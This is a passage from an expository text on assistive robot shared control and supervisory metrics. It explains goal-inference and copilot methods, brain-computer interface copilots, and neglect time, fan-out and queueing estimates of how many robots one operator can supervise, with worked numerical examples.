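A robot that predicts one goal and then blends also wastes chances to help. While it is unsure whether the user wants the mug or the bottle, its confidence is low and it does little, even if some movement would be useful for both. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed a method that never has to settle on one goal. It keeps a probability *b*(*g*) for every goal *g* and updates these each time the user moves the stick, using a model of how a person with each goal would steer. It then considers each action the robot could take, works out the expected cost *Q<sub>g</sub>* of finishing the task from there if *g* is the true goal, and picks the action with the lowest average:

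best action = the one that minimises Σ *b*(*g*) × *Q<sub>g</sub>*(action)

The table gives invented costs, in seconds left until the hand reaches the object, for a hand some distance from both.

| Next move | If she wants the mug | If she wants the bottle | Average at 50% bottle | Average at 90% bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the mug | 8 | 14 | 11 | 13.4 |
| Towards the bottle | 14 | 8 | 11 | 8.6 |
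| Forwards, between them | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

At 50% the robot moves forwards between the two objects, which saves time whichever one she wants. It turns towards the bottle only when the bottle's probability passes five in six (about 83%). The method also avoids the pillar, because it averages the penalty for each action across goals rather than averaging the actions themselves. Hitting the pillar carries a high penalty whatever the user's goal, so its average penalty is also high.

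This kind of problem is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which some relevant fact, here the user's goal, is hidden. An exact solution would take too long to compute, so Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which evaluates each action as if the goal would become known straight afterwards. Under that assumption, there is no benefit in acting to gain information, so the robot will never make a movement just to see how the user reacts, and it would need a separate rule to stop and ask her.

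The method also assumes that the user steers as she would without help, but there is some evidence against this. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, people steered less precisely when the robot was aggressive, which made their goals harder to predict. Stronger help may therefore weaken the evidence it is based on. Even so, in Javdani and colleagues' own user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input with this method than with a predict-then-blend method.

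### Picking the closest acceptable action

Javdani and colleagues' method needs a list of possible goals, a model of how the user steers towards each, and a model of how the robot moves. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) set out to do without all three. Their software, which they call a copilot, learns by trial and error how valuable each action is, given its sensor readings and the user's current command. Its reward combines a built-in part, such as a penalty for moving dangerously fast, with a part based on the user's success or failure at the end of each attempt.

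The copilot first rejects actions with a much lower value than the best one, then picks the remaining action closest to what the user asked for. Reddy and colleagues chose this over always carrying out the highest-value action because people steer by watching what their own commands do. If the machine keeps ignoring the commands, the user loses that feedback and the commands get worse.

To apply the rule, the copilot subtracts the lowest value from every value, so that the worst action scores zero. An action is acceptable if its adjusted value is at least (1 − *t*) times that of the best action, where *t* is the copilot's tolerance for poor commands. (The paper writes this as α, the same letter that Dragan and Srinivasa use for the blending weight, but the two work in opposite directions. A tolerance of 1 leaves the user in charge.)

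Reddy and colleagues mainly tested the copilot on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a falling spacecraft to a landing site. The player can steer left, right or neither way, with the main engine on or off, which makes six possible actions. Suppose the craft is falling fast and the player steers left with the engine off. The values below are invented.

| Action | Estimated value | Adjusted value | Settings in common with the player's command |
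|---|---|---|---|
| Left, engine off (the player's command) | −40 | 20 | 2 |
| Left, engine on | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| Neither, engine off | −50 | 10 | 1 |
| Right, engine off | −60 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither, engine on | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Right, engine on | 30 | 90 | 0 |

With *t* = 0.6, an action needs an adjusted value of at least 40, so only the three with the engine on are acceptable. The copilot picks the one closest to the player's command, "left, engine on", which slows the fall but keeps the player's direction. With *t* = 0, only the best action is acceptable, and the craft stops going left. With *t* = 0.9, the minimum drops to 10, and the copilot carries out the player's command unchanged. The subtraction matters when every value is negative. Without it, if the best action were worth −10, the minimum would be 40% of that, or −4, and no action would reach it.

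Twelve people each played 30 rounds with the copilot and 30 without it, with *t* at 0.6 while they were pressing keys. All twelve landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot. On its own, the copilot had no information about where the landing site was. Teams of a person and a copilot succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but they also crashed more often. The researchers had strengthened the craft's legs because the original game was too hard for most people.

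Four people also had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object. They too did much better with the copilot, although Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal. The drone test also provides little evidence about the rule in the table, because *t* was 1 when the person was pressing a key and 0 when they weren't. Either the person or the copilot therefore had full control at any moment, which is closer to traded control with a very quick handover. People turned the camera towards the object and then let the copilot fly to the pad.

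The most relevant results for someone who can give only a little input come from a simulated player that only pushed the craft sideways towards the landing site, ignoring gravity and never using the main engine. Reddy and colleagues suggest that this may be all a human user is willing to do. A tolerance of 0 worked best for this player, while about 0.5 worked best for players that steered well but reacted slowly or made occasional mistakes. When input is very weak, the copilot therefore does better if it uses the input to infer the user's goal instead of copying the user's action.

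A copilot also had to be trained with the kind of player it would help. The sideways-only player landed successfully in 46% of rounds when its copilot had trained with it, but in at most 10% when the copilot had trained with other players or with none. A copilot developed with able-bodied testers could therefore help a disabled user much less than it helped the testers.

### Two axes for a seven-jointed arm

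The methods so far correct the user's command after she gives it. Another approach changes what the joystick does. In *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019), the robot learns from demonstrations of a task which combinations of joint movements are useful, then assigns them to the joystick. For example, one axis might tip the arm through a whole pouring motion that would otherwise require the user to control several joints and switch modes several times.

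A common way to let a two-axis joystick control a seven-joint arm is to train a neural network with a bottleneck. The first half of the network compresses each demonstrated movement of the seven joints into two numbers, and the second half reconstructs the movement from those numbers and the arm's current position. After training, the designer removes the first half and lets the joystick supply the two numbers. Because the arm's position is also an input, the same push can have different effects depending on where the arm is. For example, it might stab a piece of food near a plate but level the fork near the user's mouth.

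Losey and colleagues list three properties such controls need. The user must be able to reach the positions in the demonstrations by some sequence of pushes (controllability). A given push should have similar effects when the arm is in similar positions (consistency). A harder push should move the arm further (scaling). Consistency matters most for someone learning the controls, because she can't predict what a push will do if its effect changes abruptly as the arm moves.

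In two user studies with eating and cooking tasks, people worked more efficiently and found the tasks easier with the learned controls than with existing shared-autonomy methods or the control scheme that assistive arms currently use. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) then added two features. The first helps the user reach and hold a goal, since coarse controls can make the last few centimetres difficult. The second learns which way each user expects the arm to move for each stick direction, because the learned controls don't necessarily move the arm up when the user pushes the stick up.

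The main limit comes from the demonstrations. With two axes, the user can choose from only a two-dimensional set of movements at any moment, and that set may not include pulling a drawer open if nobody demonstrated it. Goal prediction has a similar limit, because a robot whose only listed goals are the mug and the bottle will interpret a reach for the salt as a clumsy reach for one of them. A designer can have the robot check whether any listed goal explains the input well and, if none does, return full control to the user. Full control is slow, but it lets her demonstrate the new task.

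### Brain signals and AI copilots

Brain signals recorded through the scalp are a weaker and less reliable input than a joystick. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested whether an AI copilot could make up for this. Four people each wore a cap of electrodes, and software converted the recordings into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. Three had no motor impairment and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

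In the first task, participants moved a cursor to one of eight targets and held it there for half a second. A 2026 review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, reports that the copilot increased the rate at which they hit targets by a factor of 2.1 for the unimpaired participants and 3.9 for the paralysed one.

The second task was to move blocks onto crosses with a robot arm. The user steered the arm above the table, while a camera system located the blocks and crosses. When the arm came within 2.54 cm of a block or cross it could use, the software took over and picked up or put down the block. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 cm apart, so the user had to get the arm to roughly the right place but didn't have to judge the grasp.

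With the copilot, the paralysed participant moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes, which he couldn't do without it. The review gives his success rate with help as 93%. The paper's supplement also gives more modest counts for a simpler task with one block per trial.

| Participant | Successful without copilot | Successful with copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
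| Unimpaired participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

A likely reason for the gap between 93% and 10 in 32 is that the four-block task allowed corrections. The participant could pick up a block that ended up on the wrong cross, whereas a one-block trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere or used up 40 seconds of moving time. The copilot made steering easier, but it often didn't get the block to the right place the first time. For tasks where a mistake is hard to undo, such as pouring a hot drink, the one-block figure is probably the better guide.

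The copilot also made mistakes. In four of the paralysed participant's seven four-block trials, an earlier version of the software also used the direction of his steering to guess which block or cross he wanted. It twice failed to put a block down on a cross the arm had reached, and once picked up the wrong block. Each error delayed him by 5 to 18 seconds.

The mix of participants also limits the results. The team tested two other people with paraplegia for a day but couldn't decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue, and two more volunteers left for personal reasons. The researchers note that other mental or physical actions might have worked for the first two, but the gains still apply to people whose signals the software could already read to some extent. People paralysed only from the waist down can usually work a joystick, so the study doesn't cover those who would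 most need to control an arm by brain signal.

Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, compared several ways to divide the work between user and robot, from steering the robot directly by brain signal to naming a goal and letting the robot plan the rest. According to an editorial, *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* (2026), workload was significantly lower at higher autonomy, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency. A user who only names a goal supervises the robot rather than sharing control of its movement. That may be better for someone who finds every command slow and tiring, as long as the robot knows all the goals she might want.

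### Doing better but feeling less in control

People don't always prefer the help that makes them faster. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, preferences mostly followed completion times, but on easy reaches where the robot was right, some students chose the slightly slower timid design because they felt more in control. Users in Javdani and colleagues' study were also divided about a method that made them faster, and they described a trade-off between speed and control. Lunar Lander players thought the copilot helped them avoid crashes but was somewhat inconsistent and slowed the descent too much.

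Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether users prefer automation. Dragan and Srinivasa cite one in which users preferred to click on a goal and let a simulated robot do everything, and another in which people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control for grasping objects. They suggest that task difficulty explains the difference, because the task in the first study was hard and automation saved a lot of time, while in the second the two modes took about equally long. This explanation fits their own results, but it was made after the fact.

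Feeling in control is also an unreliable sign of being in control. Some of the students followed the aggressive robot's movement with their own arms and didn't realise it had taken over. They were content because the robot happened to be doing what they wanted. On a questionnaire, they would have reported a good sense of control when they had none, and they would have found out only when the robot headed for the wrong object.

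Some researchers have tried to make robots account for the user's willingness to accept help. The robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of how people adapt to its recent behaviour. It guides them towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their own preference, while trying to keep their trust. This suits a user who cares only about getting the task done, but a person may have reasons for her preference that the robot's measure of success leaves out, such as wanting to take the mug by its handle because the sides are hot. A simpler safeguard is to let her set the strength of the help herself, with a single dial that controls either the blending weight or Reddy and colleagues' tolerance.

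## Measuring how long a robot can be left alone

Shared control can make each movement of the joystick accomplish more, but someone still has to hold it. A robot frees its operator for other work only if it keeps doing something useful when she looks away. In the early 2000s, a group at Brigham Young University in Utah developed measures of how long a robot can do this and how much of the operator's time it takes when she returns to it. Engineers still use these measures, and *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023), a paper on working with robots through a voice assistant, describes them as among the most standard and most cited in the field.

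The measures are based on three durations. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time (NT) as the time an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold, and interaction time (IT) as the time the operator can expect to spend bringing it back to peak performance. Activity time (AT), from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004), is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command before it finishes, gets stuck or receives a new command.

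Activity time and neglect time differ when the operator watches a robot that is already working. Suppose the search robot from the smoke alarm example drives along a corridor for 30 seconds, and the operator watches for the first 20 because she doesn't trust its distance counter. Its activity time is 30 seconds, but its neglect time is only the 10 seconds she has left for anything else.

### What fills the interaction time

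Olsen and Wood split interaction time into four parts. An operator with several search robots first looks them over and decides which one needs attention (monitoring and selection). She then works out where that robot is and what it was doing (context switching), decides what it should do next (problem solving), and enters the instruction (giving the command). Someone who runs one robot and has no other work mostly does the last two.

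In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich thought context switching was probably the main limit on how many robots one person could run, however capable the robots were. For example, when an operator returns to a robot, its forward-facing camera shows her what is ahead, but she has to remember or look up what is beside and behind it. A display of the robot's surroundings saves her that work. A mixed fleet makes switching harder because she also has to recall what each type of robot can do.

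Giving the command usually takes up a small part of the time an operator spends on a robot. Suppose the operator spends 3 seconds choosing a robot, 6 seconds working out its situation, 8 seconds planning and 3 seconds clicking on the map. A control that halved the clicking time would save 1.5 of those 20 seconds, while a display that halved the time for working out the situation would save 3.

### From two times to a number of robots

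If each command keeps a robot busy for AT and costs the operator IT, then her fan-out (FO), the number of similar robots she can operate, is

FO = AT / IT

A robot may also be active during part of the interaction. Let *O* be the share of the interaction time in which it is active. Its activity time is then that share plus the time it works alone:

AT = *O* × IT + NT

Dividing by IT gives

FO = NT / IT + *O*

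Crandall and colleagues reached a similar formula by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. If the search robot can work alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 20, the operator can deal with three other robots before the first needs her again, so she can run four in total, or NT/IT + 1.

The two formulas agree when *O* is 1, meaning that a robot keeps working throughout the interaction. When *O* is smaller, one formula gives the number of robots in rotation and the other, the fan-out, gives the average number making progress. If each search robot stands still for half of every interaction, *O* is 0.5, and the operator has four robots in rotation but a fan-out of 3.5.

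The share of the operator's time that one robot takes up is its attention demand:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

The search robot needs 20/80, or 25%, of a person's attention. The inverse of this fraction is NT/IT + 1, which gives a fan-out of four.

Olsen and Wood illustrated the formulas with a car and a factory robot. A car is nearly always moving while the driver steers, so *O* is close to 1. The car can hardly be left alone: if the driver steers for 20 seconds and can look away for one, the fan-out is 1/20 + 1, or 1.05, and the attention demand is 95%. A factory robot does nothing while a technician sets it up, so *O* is 0, but the robot may then run for months. With one day of setup and 60 days of running, the fan-out is 60 and the attention demand is 1/61, or 1.6%.

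These numbers are upper limits. Crandall and colleagues assume that the robots are alike and do independent jobs. The calculation also holds only if no two robots need help at the same moment, so estimates of team size have to allow for time robots spend waiting.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. That may suit a robot surveying rocks and trees along its route, but it is useless for one that has to reach a fire. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that its attention demand went up. Olsen and Goodrich also count reprogramming as interaction. If a robot runs unattended for a week and then takes an engineer four days to adjust,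 its attention demand is 4/11, or 36%, even if its operator never touched the controls.

### How performance falls after the operator looks away

Neglect time depends on where the designer sets the threshold for acceptable performance, so it helps to measure the whole decline. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* (2003), Crandall and Goodrich proposed two curves. One shows how a robot's expected performance changes while the operator ignores it, and the other how performance recovers once the operator returns.

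They expected the decline to differ between designs. A teleoperated robot can perform very well, but its performance drops to nothing almost as soon as the operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot performs at a steady level, though usually a lower one. In designs between these two, performance declines gradually. The recovery curve starts with a few seconds in which the operator is still finding out what is going on, and performance may keep falling. The operator therefore has to return a little before performance falls to the threshold.

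A gradual performance curve can hide sudden failures. Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that drives at full speed until it hits an obstacle and then stops. Its performance declines smoothly only when an experimenter averages many trips with obstacles at different distances. When that average falls by half, half of the robots may have stopped, and an operator who returns then has an even chance of finding hers stuck. Crandall and colleagues suggest an alternative threshold, the time for which the designer can be 90% confident that the robot won't fail. This may be a better threshold where a stopped robot is dangerous.

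For robots driving through a maze, the group measured performance as the speed at which the robot approached its goal, divided by its top speed. A score of 1 meant the robot was heading for the goal as fast as it could, 0 meant no progress, and a negative score meant it was moving away. They measured distance along the shortest open route, so a robot that drove into a dead end scored below zero even if the goal was just behind the wall.

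### Using a second task to measure attention

Experimenters cannot directly observe how much attention an operator gives a robot, so they give her a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measure how much of it she completes.

Crandall (2003) used this method in *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* to compare direct teleoperation with a form of shared control in which the robot used sonar to help the driver avoid obstacles. Four people with no experience of the robot drove it around a floor of a university building with a joystick in one hand and answered arithmetic problems with a mouse in the other.

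| Average of four drivers | Direct control | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on arithmetic | 38% | 57% |
| Driving performance (fastest possible time ÷ actual time) | 63% | 85% |
| Problems attempted per minute | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Problems answered correctly | 74% | 83% |

Shared control cut a typical run from about 270 seconds to 200, close to the fastest possible time of 170, while the drivers also did more arithmetic. Every driver did better on every measure, moved the joystick more smoothly and preferred shared control. The study was small, and Crandall counted all the time an unanswered problem was on the screen as time away from the robot, although the drivers could glance back at the robot.

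The drivers kept a hand on the joystick throughout, so these results don't mean that shared control made the robot safe to leave alone. If 57% of a driver's time is free, the attention demand is 43%, which would imply a fan-out of 2.3. But when Crandall tested shared-control teleoperation with the joystick not in use, performance fell to zero almost immediately. In the formulas, a person is either attending to a robot or ignoring it, so designers should not use them to calculate how many extra vehicles a driver could handle with the attention left over while driving.

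To measure the curves, experimenters have to make people leave the robot alone. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students drive simulated robots through mazes in 120 ten-minute sessions. Students worked with a robot for as long as they liked and then clicked a button. The software locked them out of that robot for a random time, up to a minute for the most independent design, and gave them another robot or some arithmetic to do before sending them back. If the students had chosen when to return, they could have rescued each robot just as it got into trouble, leaving no data for the lower part of the curve.

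The experiment compared three designs, one of which was shared-control teleoperation. In the point-to-point design, the student told the robot what to do at the next junction, such as turn left. In the scripted design, she placed a series of points on a map for the robot to visit. In a moderately difficult maze, scripted robots were still working at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds alone, while the other two designs had reached or approached zero. Once the student came back, teleoperated robots recovered within a few seconds, while the other designs took more than ten.

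Maze difficulty made a large difference. The experimenters rated it from 0 to 1 by the number of junctions and the amount of clutter. At a difficulty of 0.2, the point-to-point robot's performance fell from 0.6 to 0.15 over 30 seconds. At 0.6, it started at about 0.42 and reached nearly zero in 12 seconds. If both declines were linear, a performance threshold of 0.3 would give a neglect time of 20 seconds in the easy maze and just over 3 in the hard one. Raising the threshold to 0.45 would cut the easy maze's neglect time to 10 seconds, and in the hard maze the robot would be below the threshold from the start. A neglect time is therefore of little use to a designer without the threshold and a description of the surroundings.

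Crandall also found that average performance for the point-to-point robot in the easy maze rose until attention demand reached about 50% and then fell. At 30% it was only slightly below the peak. By the inverse formula, 50% allows two robots and 30% allows three, so accepting slightly slower robots could add one to the team.

Interaction time also depended on how long the robot had been left alone. Students who returned to a scripted robot after 20 or 40 seconds often just checked that it was still following its list of points. After 60 seconds the robot was more likely to have reached its goal, in which case they had to plan a new route. Doubling the time between visits may therefore not halve an operator's work, because each visit may take longer.

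The group repeated part of the experiment with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight students played Tetris as the second task. In the simulator, the scripted design had been better than the point-to-point design on almost every measure. On the real robot, the point-to-point design reached higher performance, although its performance still declined faster. The real robot did not know its exact position, so it sometimes went to the wrong place when a student put a point on the map. Neglect curves from a simulator may therefore rank two designs in the wrong order if the real robot has a weakness that the simulator omits.

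A test on this scale is expensive. Crandall also estimated the curves from only three people per design, using extra smoothing to fill the gaps. The results were usually within 0.2 of those from the full study, and the scripted design still performed better than the point-to-point one. But 0.2 is a large error when average performance is about 0.5, so a small test is better for choosing between designs than for setting a neglect time. Crandall and colleagues also warn that the numbers apply only to operators with skills similar to those of the people tested.

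Olsen and Goodrich give a shortcut for designers who already know the neglect time. If *F* is the share of the operator's time that is free, then

IT = NT × (1 − *F*) / *F*

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and the operator has 75% of her time free, her interaction time is 20 seconds. In practice, experimenters can estimate *F* only from her score on the second task, which also depends on how hard she tries. *Plan or not* (2014), an experiment on search and rescue with a remote robot, therefore deducted marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. It reported a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. These correspond to attention demands of about 43% and 60%, so planning freed about a sixth of the operator's time, which was not enough for a third robot.

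### Why tests of a robot on its own give the wrong answer

Measuring neglect time without an operator would be much cheaper. Olsen and Wood tried this by putting a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, giving it a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the robots ran unattended when people used them.

Videotapes showed two reasons why users left the robots alone for less time than they could have. Users often saw a dead end coming and redirected the robot early, even though it could have driven on for some time. They also didn't trust the robots to sort out small problems, so they sent them on shorter trips than the robots could manage. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much of a robot's activity the user watched.

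Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which they could read from a log of commands and movements. This measure reflects users' caution, so it varies with how much they trust the robot. Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less than the ones in their study, which never crashed or broke down. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* describes a later model that handles trust separately, by adding an indirect interaction time that depends on trust and neglect tolerance.

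### Racing robots through mazes

Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving each user more robots than anyone could use and counting how many were active on average. They noted that the obvious method, adding robots until the team stops getting faster, requires many trials at every team size, and that a realistic task can last from 20 minutes to several hours.

This count can be too low if the task doesn't provide enough work for all the robots the operator could manage, a problem Olsen and Wood called task saturation. For example, if only two targets remain and their locations are known, a third robot adds nothing. Crowding also lowers the count. In early trials, all the robots started in one corner, and those at the back were stuck behind the ones in front. Olsen and Wood then spread the robots around the edge of the maze and hid every area that no robot had visited, so that users had to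 search the whole maze. Even then, the number of active robots fell towards the end of a run as the unsearched area shrank. A designer who measures a low fan-out should therefore check whether there was enough work before blaming the robots or the display.

Saturation also depends on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), a study of large simulated swarms, found that performance on some tasks never levelled off as the number of robots grew. It credits Olsen and Wood with finding a limit of about eight robots, but the races in their 2004 paper produced no single limit. The average number of active robots ranged from 0.89 to 9.09, depending on the robot and the maze.

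Some of the first volunteers had taken the money without trying very hard, so Olsen and Wood turned the experiment into races. Eight people at identical workstations competed for cash prizes in eight races. Each person had 18 robots and directed them by dragging a goal marker for each one across the screen. The task was to touch ten hidden targets with the robots as quickly as possible.

There were three types of robot. The simple robot drove straight at its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robot slid off obstacles as long as it could keep getting closer to its goal, but got trapped in dead ends. The planning robot could see everything within a certain radius and found the shortest path through that area, so only larger dead ends stopped it. All three used the same display and controls.

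The table shows the results with obstacles covering 35% and 22% of the maze, and with a smaller display that made users scroll. Olsen and Wood use interaction effort as a substitute for interaction time.

| | Simple | Bouncing | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-out, 35% obstacles | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
| Fan-out, 22% obstacles | 1.84 | 3.36 | 9.09 |
| Fan-out, 35% obstacles, scrolling | 1.12 | 2.47 | 3.97 |
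| Interaction effort, 35% obstacles | 3.06 | 2.77 | 2.88 |
| Interaction effort, 22% obstacles | 2.88 | 3.38 | 2.69 |
| Interaction effort, 35% obstacles, scrolling | 4.48 | 3.47 | 3.63 |

Better navigation more than tripled fan-out in the cluttered maze. Removing some obstacles helped the planning robot most, raising its fan-out by 78%, compared with 26% for the simple robot and 14% for the bouncing one. Scrolling raised interaction effort by 46% for the simple robot and by 25% and 26% for the other two.

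### Inferring the effort instead of timing it

Olsen and Wood rearranged the fan-out formula and divided activity time by fan-out instead of timing the interactions directly. Most of the work in an interaction happens in the user's head, so timing mouse use would capture only the giving of commands. They called the result interaction effort because they claimed only that it could show which of two interfaces was easier to use, not that it was an exact time.

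This made the formula hard to check, because they were using it to calculate one of its own terms. They tested it by checking whether interaction effort was the same for all three robots, as it should be since the robots shared an interface. They found no statistically significant difference between the robots in the 35% and 22% mazes, and took this as support for the formula.

If activity time is averaged over all commands, interaction effort is the average time between commands. For example, if a race lasts 600 seconds and a user gives 200 commands, each of which keeps a robot active for 15 seconds, the total activity is 3,000 seconds. An average of five robots are therefore active at once, and interaction effort is 15/5, or 3 seconds, the same as 600 seconds divided by 200 commands. Because the formula is always arithmetically true, the races tested whether people give commands to clever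 robots at the same pace as to simple ones. Time a user spends distracted between commands also raises interaction effort, which makes the interface look worse.

The evidence for a constant pace is fairly weak. In the 22% maze, interaction effort was 26% higher for the bouncing robot than for the planning robot. Scrolling raised effort by about the same amount for those two robots, yet Olsen and Wood treated the first difference as chance and the second as a real effect. The scrolling result is more convincing than any single increase because effort rose for all three robots, but designers have reason to be wary of a difference this size between two interfaces tested once.

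### Where the formula broke down

In the scrolling races, effort was significantly higher for the simple robot than for the other two, which contradicts the formula's assumption that interaction time is a fixed property of the interface. The simple robot's fan-out was only 1.12, so users were almost fully occupied with one robot. They spent their time entering one short command after another, with little planning, and scrolling interfered with this.

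Olsen and Wood then varied the robots' speed in another set of races. A faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, so its neglect time falls even though its intelligence and interface stay the same. At the highest speed, users of the simple robot had an average of only 0.89 robots moving, so they couldn't keep even one going all the time. Interaction effort rose to 3.67, from about 3.1 at lower speeds. For the bouncing robot, effort instead fell from 3.51 to 2.53 as speed increased fivefold, while fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. Olsen and Wood attribute the drop in effort to people spending less time monitoring robots and switching between them when fewer are active.

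If that is right, interaction time measured with one robot is too short for a team. Suppose the search robot can work alone for 60 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention when it is the operator's only robot. The formula then gives a fan-out of seven. If each extra robot adds one second of looking around to every interaction, each of the seven robots would need 16 seconds. The operator would have to fit six interactions into 60 seconds but would have time for only 3.75, so she could manage only five robots. A designer therefore needs to measure interaction time again with several robots running, even if neglect time comes from tests of one.

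## Estimating how many robots one person can supervise

Suppose each robot in a warehouse can work alone for 110 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of an operator's time. The fan-out formula, NT/IT + 1, gives 110/10 + 1, or 12 robots. Helping all 12 takes 120 seconds, the same as one robot's cycle of work and help, so the operator is always busy and no robot waits. But this works only if every robot runs for exactly 110 seconds and the requests for help are evenly spaced. If one robot gets stuck after 60 seconds and another after 160, two will sometimes need help at once, and one will have to wait. At other times no robot needs help, and the operator can't save that idle time for when several do.

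### Adding the time robots spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding wait time (WT), the time a robot that needs help waits before a person attends to it:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

They distinguish three kinds of waiting. Suppose a warehouse robot stops in front of a fallen box. While the operator works out what it should do and tells it, the robot is waiting during the interaction. If she has to finish with another robot first, it waits in a queue. If she is free but hasn't noticed that it stopped, it waits because she has lost situation awareness. Interaction time (IT) already includes the first kind of waiting, so wait time (WT) covers only the other two.

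Cummings and Mitchell offer the corrected formula as a more realistic upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not as an exact prediction. They think the correction matters most for vehicles such as drones, because a drone that waits too long for help may be lost.

### How long the queue gets

A designer can calculate the queue part of WT before testing a full team by assuming how the times vary. A common choice is the exponential distribution, in which most times are shorter than average and a few are much longer. It implies that a robot is equally likely to need help in the next second no matter how long it has been running. The calculation below also assumes that the operator works alone and takes calls in the order they arrive.

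Let *N* be the number of robots and *k* the number that need help at a given moment, including the one the operator is dealing with. The other *N* − *k* robots are working, so calls for help arrive at a rate of (*N* − *k*)/NT. The operator clears calls at a rate of 1/IT. Over a long shift, the number of robots in need must rise from *k* to *k* + 1 as often as it falls from *k* + 1 to *k*. Having *k* + 1 robots in need is therefore (*N* − *k*) × IT/NT times as likely as having *k*.

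For the 12 warehouse robots, IT/NT is 1/11. If the case where no robot needs help has a weight of 1, the case of one robot in need has a weight of 12/11, or 1.09. Multiplying by 11/11, 10/11, 9/11 and so on gives the remaining weights:

1 + 1.09 + 1.09 + 0.99 + 0.81 + 0.59 + 0.38 + 0.20 + 0.09 + 0.03 + 0.01 + … ≈ 6.29

The chance that no robot needs help is 1/6.29, or 16%, so the operator is busy 84% of the time. Each call takes 10 seconds, so she finishes one every 11.9 seconds on average, and each of the 12 robots gets help once every 143 seconds. A robot spends 110 of those seconds working and 10 with the operator, so it waits for about 23 seconds. Using that wait as WT, the corrected formula gives 110/33 + 1, or about 4.4 robots.

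For six robots, the weights add up to 1.91. The operator is busy 48% of the time, each robot gets help every 126 seconds, and the wait is about 6 seconds.

| Robots in the team | Operator busy | Average wait | Robots working, on average | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48% | 6 s | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 55% | 8 s | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 68% | 12 s | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 84% | 23 s | 9.3 | 4.4 |

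The last column shows that the corrected formula's answer changes with the size of the team, because WT does. The waits of a 12-robot team give a result of 4.4, which means that 12 robots are too many by this standard. It doesn't mean that the operator should have four, since robots in a team of four would wait much less. A more sensible reading is to find the team size that roughly matches the formula's answer, which is seven robots.

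Whether seven is the right number depends on how much harm waiting does. Twelve robots still get more work done than seven, with an average of 9.3 working instead of 6.0. If a stopped robot only loses time, the extra five may be worth buying. The corrected formula counts a second of waiting the same as a second of the operator's attention, although several robots can wait during the same second. This makes more sense for a drone low on fuel than for a robot that can safely stand in an aisle.

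The average wait also doesn't show how many waits are long. With 12 robots, the average is 23 seconds, but about 30% of calls take more than 30 seconds to be answered, compared with 5% with six robots. If a stopped robot becomes a hazard after 30 seconds, the designer should choose the team size by these percentages, even if the average seems acceptable.

The number of robots is also limited by how busy they keep the operator. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the warehouse, this limit would allow nine robots, because a tenth robot would keep the operator busy 74% of the time.

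A recent estimate for robot training shows why a low average workload isn't enough to establish that one person can supervise many robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) describes robots that practise handling objects while a person occasionally intervenes. In tests with one robot, a practice run with a disk lasted 2,472 seconds and took 21 seconds of a person's time. Dividing the two would suggest that one person could supervise about 118 robots. The paper estimates the workload for only ten, which would keep an operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages don't limit how many alerts could occur at once or how long waits could last, and that nobody had tested ten robots together.

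The queue calculation assumes that robots fail independently, but a network fault or a spill across a main aisle could stop several together. If all 12 warehouse robots stopped at once, the last would wait for the other 11, or about 110 seconds. Such events contribute little to an average if they are rare, so a designer needs to plan for them separately.

### Waiting for someone to notice

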